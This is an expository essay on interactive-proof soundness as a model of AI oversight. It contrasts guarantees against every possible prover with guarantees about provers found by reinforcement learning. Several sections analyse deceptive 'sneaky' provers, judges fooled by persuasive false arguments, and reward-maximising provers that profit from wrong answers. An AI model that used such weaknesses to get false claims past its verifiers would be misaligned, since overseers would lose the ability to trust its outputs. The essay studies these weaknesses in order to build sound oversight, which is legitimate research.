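# Soundness Against Every Prover and the Provers That Training Finds

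## What does a soundness guarantee promise, and what is a trained prover?

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power checks the claims of a far more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. The verifier asks questions, usually random ones, the prover answers, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and it has since become a standard tool of complexity theory and cryptography. More recently, AI safety researchers have used it as a model of oversight, with an AI system as the prover and a person or a smaller model as the verifier.

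A proof system is sound if no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim, except with small probability. An AI prover, by contrast, is one particular prover, produced by one training run from one model, and it will never have tried most of the ways to fool its verifier. That might make a weak overseer safer than the theory suggests. But the overseer might also be less safe, because the theorems assume that the prover has an honest strategy, which training may never find, and that it cannot predict the verifier's questions.

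### The definition and its quantifiers

Take a set $S$ of true claims. A verifier $V$ is a program that tosses coins and runs in time polynomial in the length of the claim $x$. A prover $P$ is any function from the messages so far to a next message. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, state two requirements, where the probabilities are over the verifier's coins:

- Completeness: if $x \in S$, then $\exists P$ such that $\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P] \geq 2/3$.
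- Soundness: if $x \notin S$, then $\forall P$, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P] \leq 1/3$.

The constants are a convention. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which studies neural-network provers and verifiers, uses a completeness error $\epsilon_c$ for true claims and a soundness error $\epsilon_s$ for false ones, with $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$.

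Completeness requires only that some prover succeeds on true claims, not that anyone has a way to find it. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, meaning every function from messages to answers, including functions that no computer could evaluate.

The soundness condition fixes the verifier first and the prover second, so it covers provers built specifically for that verifier. Such a prover may have the verifier's whole program written into it, along with the distribution of the coins. Arora and Barak point out that, given any verifier, one can compute the best prover against it in polynomial space. A soundness theorem therefore still holds if the verifier's source code is published. The prover does not have access to the outcome of the coin tosses, since its answers depend only on the messages that the verifier has sent.

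Even that secrecy is only partly necessary. In a public-coin proof, the verifier's messages are its coin tosses, and any private-coin proof with $k$ rounds has a public-coin counterpart with at most $k+2$ rounds. But the prover must still answer each question before it sees the next toss, and the theorem doesn't apply to a prover that can predict the coins.

The definition allows some error because the verifier's coin flips would otherwise be of no use. If soundness had to hold with certainty, the verifier could check only the class NP, the problems for which a true claim has a short written certificate. With a small error allowed, interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

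### A worked case: graphs that are not the same

The usual first example is graph non-isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renumbering. Showing that they are *not* isomorphic is harder, because $n$ points have $n!$ renumberings and the verifier would have to rule out all of them. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair.

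Interaction gets round this. Both parties see the graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$, and the prover claims that they differ. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick $G_1$ or $G_2$, renumbers its points at random, and sends the resulting graph $H$.
2. The prover names the graph from which $H$ came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

Suppose $G_1$ is a path through four points and $G_2$ is a star, with one point in the middle joined to the other three. However the verifier renumbers the points, the star has a point with three lines and the path does not, so an honest prover answers correctly every time. With thousands of points the difference may be harder to spot, so the prover needs its computing power.

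Now suppose the claim is false, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are both four-point paths with different numbering. There are twelve ways to number such a path, and a random renumbering of either graph yields each with the same probability, so $H$ carries no information about the coin. If the prover answers "$G_1$" with probability $q$ when it sees a given $H$, it is right with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is. This argument doesn't depend on the prover's intelligence or training. Lecture notes from MIT use the same calculation, and Bun (2023), in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, states the bound for any prover strategy.

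A guarantee with an error of 1/2 is not very useful, but the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the round with fresh coins and accepting only if the prover passes every time. A cheating prover passes two rounds with probability 1/4 and twenty rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The honest prover still passes all twenty. If the honest prover sometimes fails too, the verifier can instead take the majority verdict over $m$ repetitions, and the error shrinks exponentially in $m$.

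Repetition works here because a cheating prover succeeds only by luck, and it is less likely to be lucky in every round as more rounds are added. Repetition doesn't help against a false proof that the verifier would accept however its coins land.

### How training makes a prover

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning starts with a model, usually one already trained on a large body of text, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward. A prover's reward is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.

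*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) describes the simplest form of the training loop. The model generates a batch of transcripts, each containing an answer to a problem and a conversation with the verifier about that answer. The trainer discards the transcripts that the verifier rejected, updates the parameters to make the accepted ones more probable, and repeats the process with the new parameters. Alternatively, the model can be trained to imitate transcripts from an honest prover, but this requires already having one.

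The mathematics behind the loop is short. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

This formula does not depend on whether the claim is true, so an accepted proof of a false claim pushes the parameters as hard as an accepted proof of a true one. The average is over the policy's own responses, and in practice the trainer estimates it from a finite sample. A response that the model never produces adds nothing to the estimate, however large its reward would have been. Arora and Barak's best prover is calculated over all possible answers, whereas a training run uses only the answers it sampled. Training can still make an unsampled response more likely, but only through its resemblance to responses that earned a reward.

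One widely used version of this procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and the trainer gives response $i$ an advantage of $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the verifier accepts one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of about $+2.6$ and each of the other seven about $-0.4$. If it accepts none of them, or all eight, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards do not change the policy. The standard method also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted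 from a reference model, usually the starting model.

The trained prover is the policy $\pi$ at the end of the training run. A different random seed or a longer run would have produced a different policy.

### Three error rates

The "error" of a verifier can mean at least three different quantities.

The *worst-case error* is the one in the soundness condition, the highest probability with which any prover gets any false claim past the verifier:

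$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{x \notin S}\ \max_{P}\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P].$$

The *trained prover's error*, $\varepsilon(\pi)$, is the probability that the verifier accepts when the policy $\pi$ defends a false claim, averaged over the false claims that come up in use. The *observed error* is the share of false claims that the verifier accepted when the prover defended them during the training run. Computing it requires knowing which claims were false.

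The trained prover's error never exceeds the worst-case error,

$$\varepsilon(\pi) \leq \varepsilon^*,$$

because $\pi$ is one of the provers over which the maximum runs, and an average over false claims cannot exceed the largest term in it. It makes no difference that a language model picks its words at random. A randomised prover amounts to a lottery over deterministic ones, and its success rate is an average of theirs, so some deterministic prover does at least as well.

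No such inequality holds for the observed error, because it comes from a finite sample of attempts by all the policies the run passed through, not just the final one. It can be lower or higher than the trained prover's error, and by bad luck it can exceed $\varepsilon^*$. In the twenty-round graph protocol, suppose a training run contains about a million attempts to defend a false claim, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. At least one will probably succeed (the chance is about 63%). The trainer will reward that transcript and the policy will shift towards it, but this doesn't help the prover, because the verifier tosses new coins next time and the bound still holds.

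The phrase "worst case" can refer to the claims or to the provers. For verifiers that learn from labelled examples, Hammond and Adam-Day define a worst-case loss that takes the maximum over inputs, with the strategies of prover and verifier held fixed. A verifier could do well by that measure and still fail badly against a prover it had never encountered.

When a soundness theorem holds, its claim about all provers gives a useful guarantee about a particular model. Paradise sets this as an exercise. Suppose the verifier's soundness error is at most $\delta$, and a trained model convinces it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on problems from some distribution. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $\delta$, so the model's answers are correct with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon - \delta$. This bound holds regardless of the model's internals or how it was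 produced.

Even with this bound, many of the claims the verifier accepts may be false. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 claims, only 10 of them true, and the verifier accepts every true claim and 1% of the false ones. It then accepts about 20 claims, about half of which are false. For accepted claims to be equally reliable, $\delta$ must be much smaller for a model that is rarely right than for one that is usually right.

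### A proof whose origin did not matter

The clearest recent example of the inequality comes from mathematics and involves no interaction. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The prover sends a single message, the finished proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it without using randomness. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, compare this setup directly with a prover and a verifier. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, because confidence in the result depends only on the checker.

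On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully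 understands the argument, but the certificate does not depend on anyone understanding it or on Claude being honest.

The kernel certifies a formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk. A slightly wrong definition can make a theorem easy to prove and useless. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records, rather than coming from the prover, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

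The gap is plainer in a case from the month before, in which OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the accompanying paper. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean check does not cover the paper's stronger bound.

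Lean's maintainers plan for the worst prover. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For both, it recommends that someone write the statement in a trusted file beforehand and that several kernels check the proof. This procedure still assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, the sandbox is secure, no single bug affects all the checkers, and the person who wrote the trusted file made no mistakes.

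### Verifiers without a theorem

Most of what people want from AI systems has no formal statement to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract, where "correct" means that a competent person would judge each passage to be right. The classical theorems need a computation with an exact mathematical description, and human judgment has none. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the person as an oracle, a black box that the verifier can question but cannot look into. No efficient single-prover proof exists for every computation that consults such an oracle. They construct protocols for some kinds, among them computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. (Some of these protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power.)

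Even then, soundness is relative to the oracle. The verifier learns the result that the computation would give with this person's answers. If the person is consistently wrong about a certain kind of clause, the protocol will return the wrong verdict even when it works as designed.

In practice the verifier is often a person, or a language model instructed to grade the answer, with no protocol behind it. Its worst-case error is still well defined. For a model that reads arguments of 500 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{2500}$ possible arguments for each false claim, and the worst-case error is the probability that the model accepts the most persuasive one. For this error to be small, the model would have to be unlikely to accept any of these arguments for any false claim. No theorem establishes this for any such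 judge, and there is little reason to expect one, so it is prudent to assume that $\varepsilon^*$ may be close to 1.

The trained prover's error is then still at most the worst-case error, but this bound tells us nothing useful. Suppose a grader rejects 99% of the false proofs that a starting model writes, so the prover's error is 1%. After training against that grader, the error could be lower, about the same, or close to 100%, depending on which prover training finds. We can't tell which from the grader's record before training.

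## Can a guarantee cover only the provers that training could produce?

For a human or language-model judge, the bound $\varepsilon(\pi) \leq \varepsilon^*$ is true but useless, because $\varepsilon^*$ may be close to 1. One remedy is to take the maximum over fewer provers. For a class $\mathcal{C}$ of provers, let $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{C}}$ be the highest probability with which any member of the class gets a false claim accepted. If the trained policy $\pi$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, then

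$$\varepsilon(\pi) \leq \varepsilon_{\mathcal{C}} \leq \varepsilon^*.$$

This helps only if someone can show both that $\pi$ belongs to the class and that $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{C}}$ is small, and these aims conflict. Every trained model runs in polynomial time, for instance, but so do most of the worrisome provers. The policies that a given training run could reach form a much smaller class, but nobody has a description of that class that could support a proof.

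### Provers with limited computing power

Cryptographers usually restrict the prover's running time. A proof system with *computational* soundness is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time, and the chance of successful cheating may grow with the time they spend. Such systems are called arguments. Their guarantee is weaker than *statistical* soundness, which holds against provers of unlimited power.

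Chen, Kalai and Xi construct both kinds for computations that consult an oracle, such as a human judge. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved the impossibility result that limits both. It concerns a computation that consults a random oracle many times and whose output depends on every answer. The verifier has to check all the answers, so the prover saves it no work.

Most of the protocols therefore require robustness. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The table gives the protocols' resource requirements up to logarithmic factors. Here $D$ is the depth of the computation, $d$ is the number of layers of questions, where later questions depend on earlier answers, and the statistical protocols have an error of about $2^{-\sigma}$.

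| Setting | Soundness | Oracle queries by the verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | statistical | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | statistical | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | computational | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | computational | 1 | constant |

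The computational protocol for robust computations works like this:

1. The prover lists all the questions and answers and sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that commits it to those entries.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic argument that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation produces the claimed output when run with the answers on the list.
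3. The verifier picks some positions at random. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

Suppose the computation uses 10,000 human judgements and is 1%-robust. If the claimed output is false, more than 100 of the listed answers must be wrong. A verifier that checks 500 random positions misses all of them with probability at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. 500 checks would still be enough for a 1%-robust computation with a million judgements.

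But robustness is a strong condition, and the contract example does not obviously meet it. If a contract is correct only when every passage is right, one changed answer can change the verdict. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human errors, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks here. With 1,000 passages and five readers for each, three changed answers out of 5,000 can flip the verdict on one passage, and so the verdict on the whole contract. Then $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.06%, and $1/\varepsilon$ is over 1,600, more than the number of passages.

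The protocol for low-degree oracles doesn't need robustness. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, a prover that lies about even one answer disagrees with the truth at almost every point of the field, so one random check is enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. There is no reason to think that human judgement has this form, and a person could not answer a question posed as a random point in a field.

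Computational soundness applies to a trained policy only if the policy runs in polynomial time, which is easy to show because a language model of fixed size does a limited amount of work for each token. But for any fixed hash function, there are two lists with the same fingerprint, and a program with both lists written into it can cheat very quickly. To prevent this, the verifier usually picks the hash function at random from a large family. If it does so after training, the policy's weights cannot already contain a matching pair. If it uses the same function throughout, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the training run could not find such a pair.

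Restricting provers to polynomial time excludes only those that break the cryptography. It doesn't help a judge who reads arguments without a protocol. Misleading a tired reader may take no unusual computing power, and for any single false claim, a very fast program can recite the most persuasive argument.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Computational soundness also depends on unproven hardness assumptions. Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that no efficient algorithm can break the hash functions and commitment schemes in their arguments. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted one well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with proofs checked in Lean, as GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports. The hypothesis was that for some constant $c > 0$, solving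 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* describes OpenAI's algorithm as deterministic and subexponential, and reports that it also counts the solutions of formulas with clauses of a fixed width.

The statistical protocols are unaffected because they don't assume that any problem is hard. The computational ones also survive, because they assume hardness only against attackers that run in polynomial time, and a subexponential running time such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ still grows faster than any polynomial.

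NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result also does not directly break existing encryption. One can translate an attack on a hash function into a 3-SAT problem, but the translation adds variables for the many thousands of logical operations inside the function. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables can still be slower than trying inputs one by one. GeekWeek adds that the algorithm's enormous hardware demands limit its practical effect for now.

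Results that assumed the hypothesis itself do lose their support. Most of these are proofs that some other problem has no fast algorithm. GeekWeek gives Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis. A protocol whose soundness proof assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time would need a new proof, and so would a choice of key length based on that assumption.

The main evidence that a hash function is secure is that capable people have tried and failed to break it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had the same kind of support for 27 years, until AI systems found an algorithm that refuted it. Similar systems would act as provers, so a guarantee that depends on what they cannot compute may weaken as they improve. A statistical protocol avoids this risk but needs more rounds and more oracle queries.

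### Provers that maximise reward

Reinforcement learning raises a prover's expected reward, so one might instead assume that the prover maximises it. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, study a prover that is neither honest nor malicious but wants as much money as possible. A one-round rational proof for a function $f$ is a randomised payment rule $R(x,y)$, which the verifier can compute in polynomial time, such that

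$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, f(x))] > \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{for every } y \neq f(x).$$

The prover sends only its answer, $y$. The verifier never checks $y$ and relies instead on the correct answer paying the prover the most. Azar and Micali show that, under this arrangement, a single message is enough for every problem in the class #P, which includes counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula.

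Their payment rule for this counting problem uses Brier's score, a squared-error rule for rewarding forecasts. Suppose a formula has $n$ variables, a fraction $p$ of its $2^n$ assignments satisfy it, and the prover reports the fraction $q$. The verifier tries one random assignment. With the terms collected, it pays $4q - 2q^2$ if the assignment satisfies the formula and $2 - 2q^2$ if it doesn't. The expected payment is

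$$2 - 2p + 2p^2 - 2(q-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $q = p$. A wrong report costs $2(q-p)^2$.

Suppose a formula has 20 variables, and exactly half of its $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ assignments satisfy it. The verifier wants to know whether at least half do. If the prover reports the true count, 524,288, it receives 1.5 whichever assignment the verifier tries. If it reports 524,287, the verifier concludes "no" instead of "yes". With $\delta = 2^{-20}$, the false report pays $1.5 - 2\delta - 2\delta^2$ when the assignment satisfies the formula and $1.5 + 2\delta - 2\delta^2$ when it does not. The false report therefore moves the payment up or down at random by about two millionths, but lowers it on average by only $2\delta^2 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$.

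A fully rational prover would respond to this loss, but training would not detect it. A trainer would need about $(2\delta/2\delta^2)^2 = 2^{40}$ samples, roughly a trillion, to distinguish the loss from random variation. Trying every assignment would take only a million steps. GRPO's standardisation does not help, because it scales up the noise along with the signal. If one response in a group gives the false count and the rest give the true one, the false response gets a positive advantage about half the time. With 100 variables, the loss from a miscount of one is about $10^{-60}$.

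*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) raises the same concern about commercial computing services, which may not bother to be correct when an error loses them only a fraction of a cent. The paper measures a protocol by its *utility gap*. If payments lie between 0 and 1 and the gap is $\gamma$, every strategy that gives the wrong answer earns at least $1/\gamma$ less than the best strategy, so a small $\gamma$ means a large penalty. In the counting example $\gamma$ is about $2^{40}$, but the paper constructs protocols with polynomial, logarithmic and even constant gaps. Those with a constant gap still cover many optimisation problems.

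A small $\gamma$ gives a guarantee that doesn't require the prover to be perfectly rational. Suppose a policy's expected payment, averaged over problems, is $\eta$ below the maximum. Each wrong answer lowers the expected payment by at least $1/\gamma$, so the policy can be wrong at most a fraction $\eta\gamma$ of the time. With $\gamma = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, at most 1% of its answers are wrong. The bound holds for any policy, including one found by gradient descent.

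The trainer sees the payment but usually doesn't know the maximum. In the counting protocol, a prover that always reports "exactly half" receives 1.5 every time. That is the best expected payment if half the assignments satisfy the formula, but if a quarter do, the best is 1.625. A trainer who sees an average of 1.5 therefore can't tell whether the prover is perfect or has learned nothing. Applying the bound requires knowing the optimum or proving that training gets close to it, and gradient descent can stop at a policy that is far from the best even though no small change improves it.

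Sometimes the assumption of rationality is unnecessary. Chen, McCauley and Singh show how to replace a payment between 0 and 1 with acceptance at that probability. If a clear gap separates the best expected payments for true and false claims, the result is a classical interactive proof, which is sound against every prover. *Rational arguments* instead restrict the class further, to provers that are both rational and computationally limited. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro study such protocols in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*. Verification can then take very little computation, but a policy that stopped at a poor local optimum isn't rational in the required sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

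### Provers from one model family

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness over a model family $\mathcal{H}$, meaning AI systems of a certain size and architecture, trained with certain algorithms. A prover $\pi$ writes a solution $\pi(x)$ to a problem $x$, and the verifier $v$ gives it a score between 0 and 1. Soundness requires that $v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$ for every prover $\pi' \in \mathcal{H}$ and every problem $x$ where $\pi'(x)$ is incorrect.

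The trained prover belongs to $\mathcal{H}$ by definition, but the choice of $\mathcal{H}$ determines how many other provers are excluded. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible setting of a large model's weights, the verifier must reject nearly every wrong solution, much as in the worst-case definition. This is because the condition applies to each problem separately, and for almost any wrong solution of moderate length, some setting of the weights would make the model write it. The family becomes substantially smaller only if it is limited to provers that the training algorithm can reach, and there is no usable description of that set.

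Kirchner and colleagues analyze a game in which the prover is meant to write correct solutions in a helpful role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The verifier tries to classify both provers' solutions correctly. It commits to a strategy first, expecting the prover's best response, and the outcome is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if the verifier could not do better by committing to a different strategy. They prove in Theorem 1 that the existence of such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for perfect completeness and soundness. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of *all deterministic mappings* from problems to solutions.

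A small example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose there are two equally common problems and the family contains a perfect helpful prover and two others, A and B:

- A gets both problems wrong, and the verifier rejects both of its solutions.
- B gets the first problem right and the second wrong, and the verifier accepts both of its solutions.

Suppose a prover in the sneaky role earns 0 for a correct solution, 1 for a wrong solution that the verifier rejects, and 1.5 for a wrong solution that it accepts. A then earns 1 on average and B earns 0.75, so A is the best response. The verifier makes no errors against A or the helpful prover, so it has no reason to change its strategy, even though B can fool it on the second problem. If the family contained every mapping, one member would copy A on the first problem and B on the second. That prover would earn 1.25 on average, so it would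 be the best response and expose the flaw.

Theorem 1 would cover a trained policy only if it held for a family of provers that cannot combine its members' tricks so freely, and in this example it does not hold for such a family. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and are only a subset of all mappings, and that there is no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, they settle for a low false positive rate against a limited set of attacks.

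### A deceiver as strong as the helper

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compare the deceiving prover's strength with the helpful prover's, so they do not need to know its absolute strength. A classifier called Arthur has to decide which of two classes an image belongs to from a small part of the image, called a feature. Either Merlin, the helpful prover, selects the feature to get Arthur to name the correct class, or Morgana, the deceiving prover, selects it to get Arthur to name the wrong one. Arthur is not told which of them selected it and may answer "don't know".

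The purpose is to make sure the features really indicate the class. Suppose that every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could always show Arthur the sea for a boat and the sky for an island. Arthur would classify every image correctly, but only because the two had developed a code. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat.

The theorem measures a feature by its precision. Pick an image $\mathbf{y}$ at random and let Merlin select a feature from it. The average precision, $\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}(M)$, is the probability that another random image containing the same feature belongs to the same class as $\mathbf{y}$. With equally common classes, an uninformative feature has a precision of 1/2. The bound depends on five quantities:

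- $\epsilon_c$, the completeness error: in each class, Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's features with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_c$.
- $\epsilon_s$, the soundness error: in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class with probability at most $\epsilon_s$.
- $B$, the class imbalance: the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one.
- $\alpha$, Morgana's relative success rate, which compares Morgana with Merlin on images that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully.
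- $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, which is large when a set of features is spread over many images in one class but concentrated in a few images in the other.

More precisely, let $F_l^*$ be the set of images that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class $l$. Write $\mathcal{D}_l$ for the distribution of images in class $l$ and $\mathcal{D}_{-l}$ for the other class, and let $\widehat{M}$ be Morgana and $A$ Arthur. Then

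$$\alpha = \min_{l \in \{-1,1\}} \frac{\Pr_{\mathbf{x} \sim \mathcal{D}_{-l}}[A(\widehat{M}(\mathbf{x})) = l \mid \mathbf{x} \in F_l^*]}{\Pr_{\mathbf{x} \sim \mathcal{D}_{l}}[A(M(\mathbf{x})) = l \mid \mathbf{x} \in F_l^*]}.$$

Under these definitions, Theorem 2.11 of Wäldchen and colleagues states that

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}}(M) \geq 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{t}{1 - \epsilon_c + t/B}, \qquad \text{where } t = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

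None of the players has to be optimal. Morgana only has to find the features that Merlin can find, about as reliably as he does. The theorem can therefore turn the error rate of one particular deceiver into a guarantee, which is unusual.

However, the guarantee is sensitive to $\alpha$. Suppose $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, $\epsilon_s = 0.01$ and $\kappa = B = 1$. If Morgana is as successful as Merlin, so that $\alpha = 1$, the average precision is at least 0.94. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound falls to 0.85, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it falls to 0.44, which is below the precision of an uninformative feature. The observed soundness error is 1% in all three cases, so a low error rate supports a strong guarantee only if Morgana was good at finding deceptions.

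The bound also depends on $\kappa$, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with an example. One class has six images that each show a different fruit, and one image that shows six different fish. The other class has six images that each show one of those fish, and one image that shows all six fruits. Merlin shows Arthur a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This fails only on the two images with six items, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so each feature on its own has a precision of 1/2. Here $\kappa = 6$. With more kinds of fish and fruit, the error rates approach zero while the precision stays at 1/2.

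Wäldchen and colleagues prove a separate result for a perfect Morgana, Theorem 2.7, which needs neither $\alpha$ nor $\kappa$. Suppose Arthur uses the best strategy for Merlin's choice of features. If Merlin fails or the best possible Morgana succeeds on a fraction $\epsilon_M$ of images, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on a set containing at least $1 - \epsilon_M$ of the data. A perfect Morgana is feasible when the data are small. A census record with 14 entries, for example, has only 3,432 possible seven-entry features to search.

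For larger problems, Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is not too small and $\kappa$ is not too large. They argue that the assumption about $\alpha$ is realistic if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's, but they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small $\kappa$. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always exceeded the bound computed under these assumptions. This is encouraging, although the test is limited.

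Applying this approach to a language-model prover would require deliberately training or searching for a deceiver, because the error rate of a helpful prover can't serve as $\epsilon_s$. It would also require evidence about $\alpha$. Equal computing power may not be enough to ensure a suitable $\alpha$, since a model that starts out with many honest habits may find honest arguments more easily than deceptive ones. Merlin and Morgana can also only point to parts of a real image, so the theorem doesn't address how a judge would respond to a language model, which can write anything, including false statements.

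### From average loss to worst-case loss

Hammond and Adam-Day approach the question through the training objective. For a prover-verifier pair $\sigma$, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{WC}}(\sigma \mid y=1)$ is the highest error probability on any true claim, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{WC}}(\sigma \mid y=0)$ is the highest on any false one. The verifier minimises the sum of the two. The prover minimises the first minus the second, so its loss is lowest when the verifier accepts both true and false claims. Theorem 8 states that if a problem has a valid proof system, a pair is a valid proof system for it if and only if the pair is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game.

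"Approximate" is a loose term here, because Hammond and Adam-Day set the tolerances so that the equivalence covers any system whose two error rates add up to less than 1. If the best system has errors that add up to 0.1, for example, the prover's tolerance is 0.9. Repetition can then reduce the errors. The verifier must still withstand the prover's best response from the whole strategy set, so the theorem does not restrict the provers. It offers an objective that would produce a sound verifier if training could optimise it.

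Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples, which may not produce a valid proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day study a one-message game with average losses and show that being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid proof system. In their counterexample, when one of four inputs is much more common than the others, the verifier can lower its average loss by getting that input right at the expense of the rest.

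Proposition 9 gives conditions under which minimising the average loss is enough to bring the worst loss close to its minimum. Roughly, the worst loss on a large training sample must be close to the true worst loss, and the strategy with the lowest average loss on the sample must also have a worst loss on the sample within $\rho$ of the lowest achievable. With enough examples, that strategy's true worst loss is then within $\rho + \epsilon$ of the lowest possible, with high probability.

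Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a type of problem that meets these conditions. The inputs form a compact space, similar inputs have similar losses, and inputs with nearly the worst loss are not too rare. The last requirement does much of the work. Suppose that inputs whose loss is within $\tau$ of the worst have a total probability of at least $\phi(\tau)$. The average loss is then at least $\phi(\tau)(\mathcal{L}^{\text{WC}} - \tau)$, which rearranges to

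$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{WC}} \leq \frac{\text{average loss}}{\phi(\tau)} + \tau.$$

A low average loss rules out common failures but not rare ones. If the average is 0.001 and at least 1% of inputs come within 0.05 of the worst loss, the worst loss is at most 0.15. But if only one input in a million comes that close, the formula gives a limit of about 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

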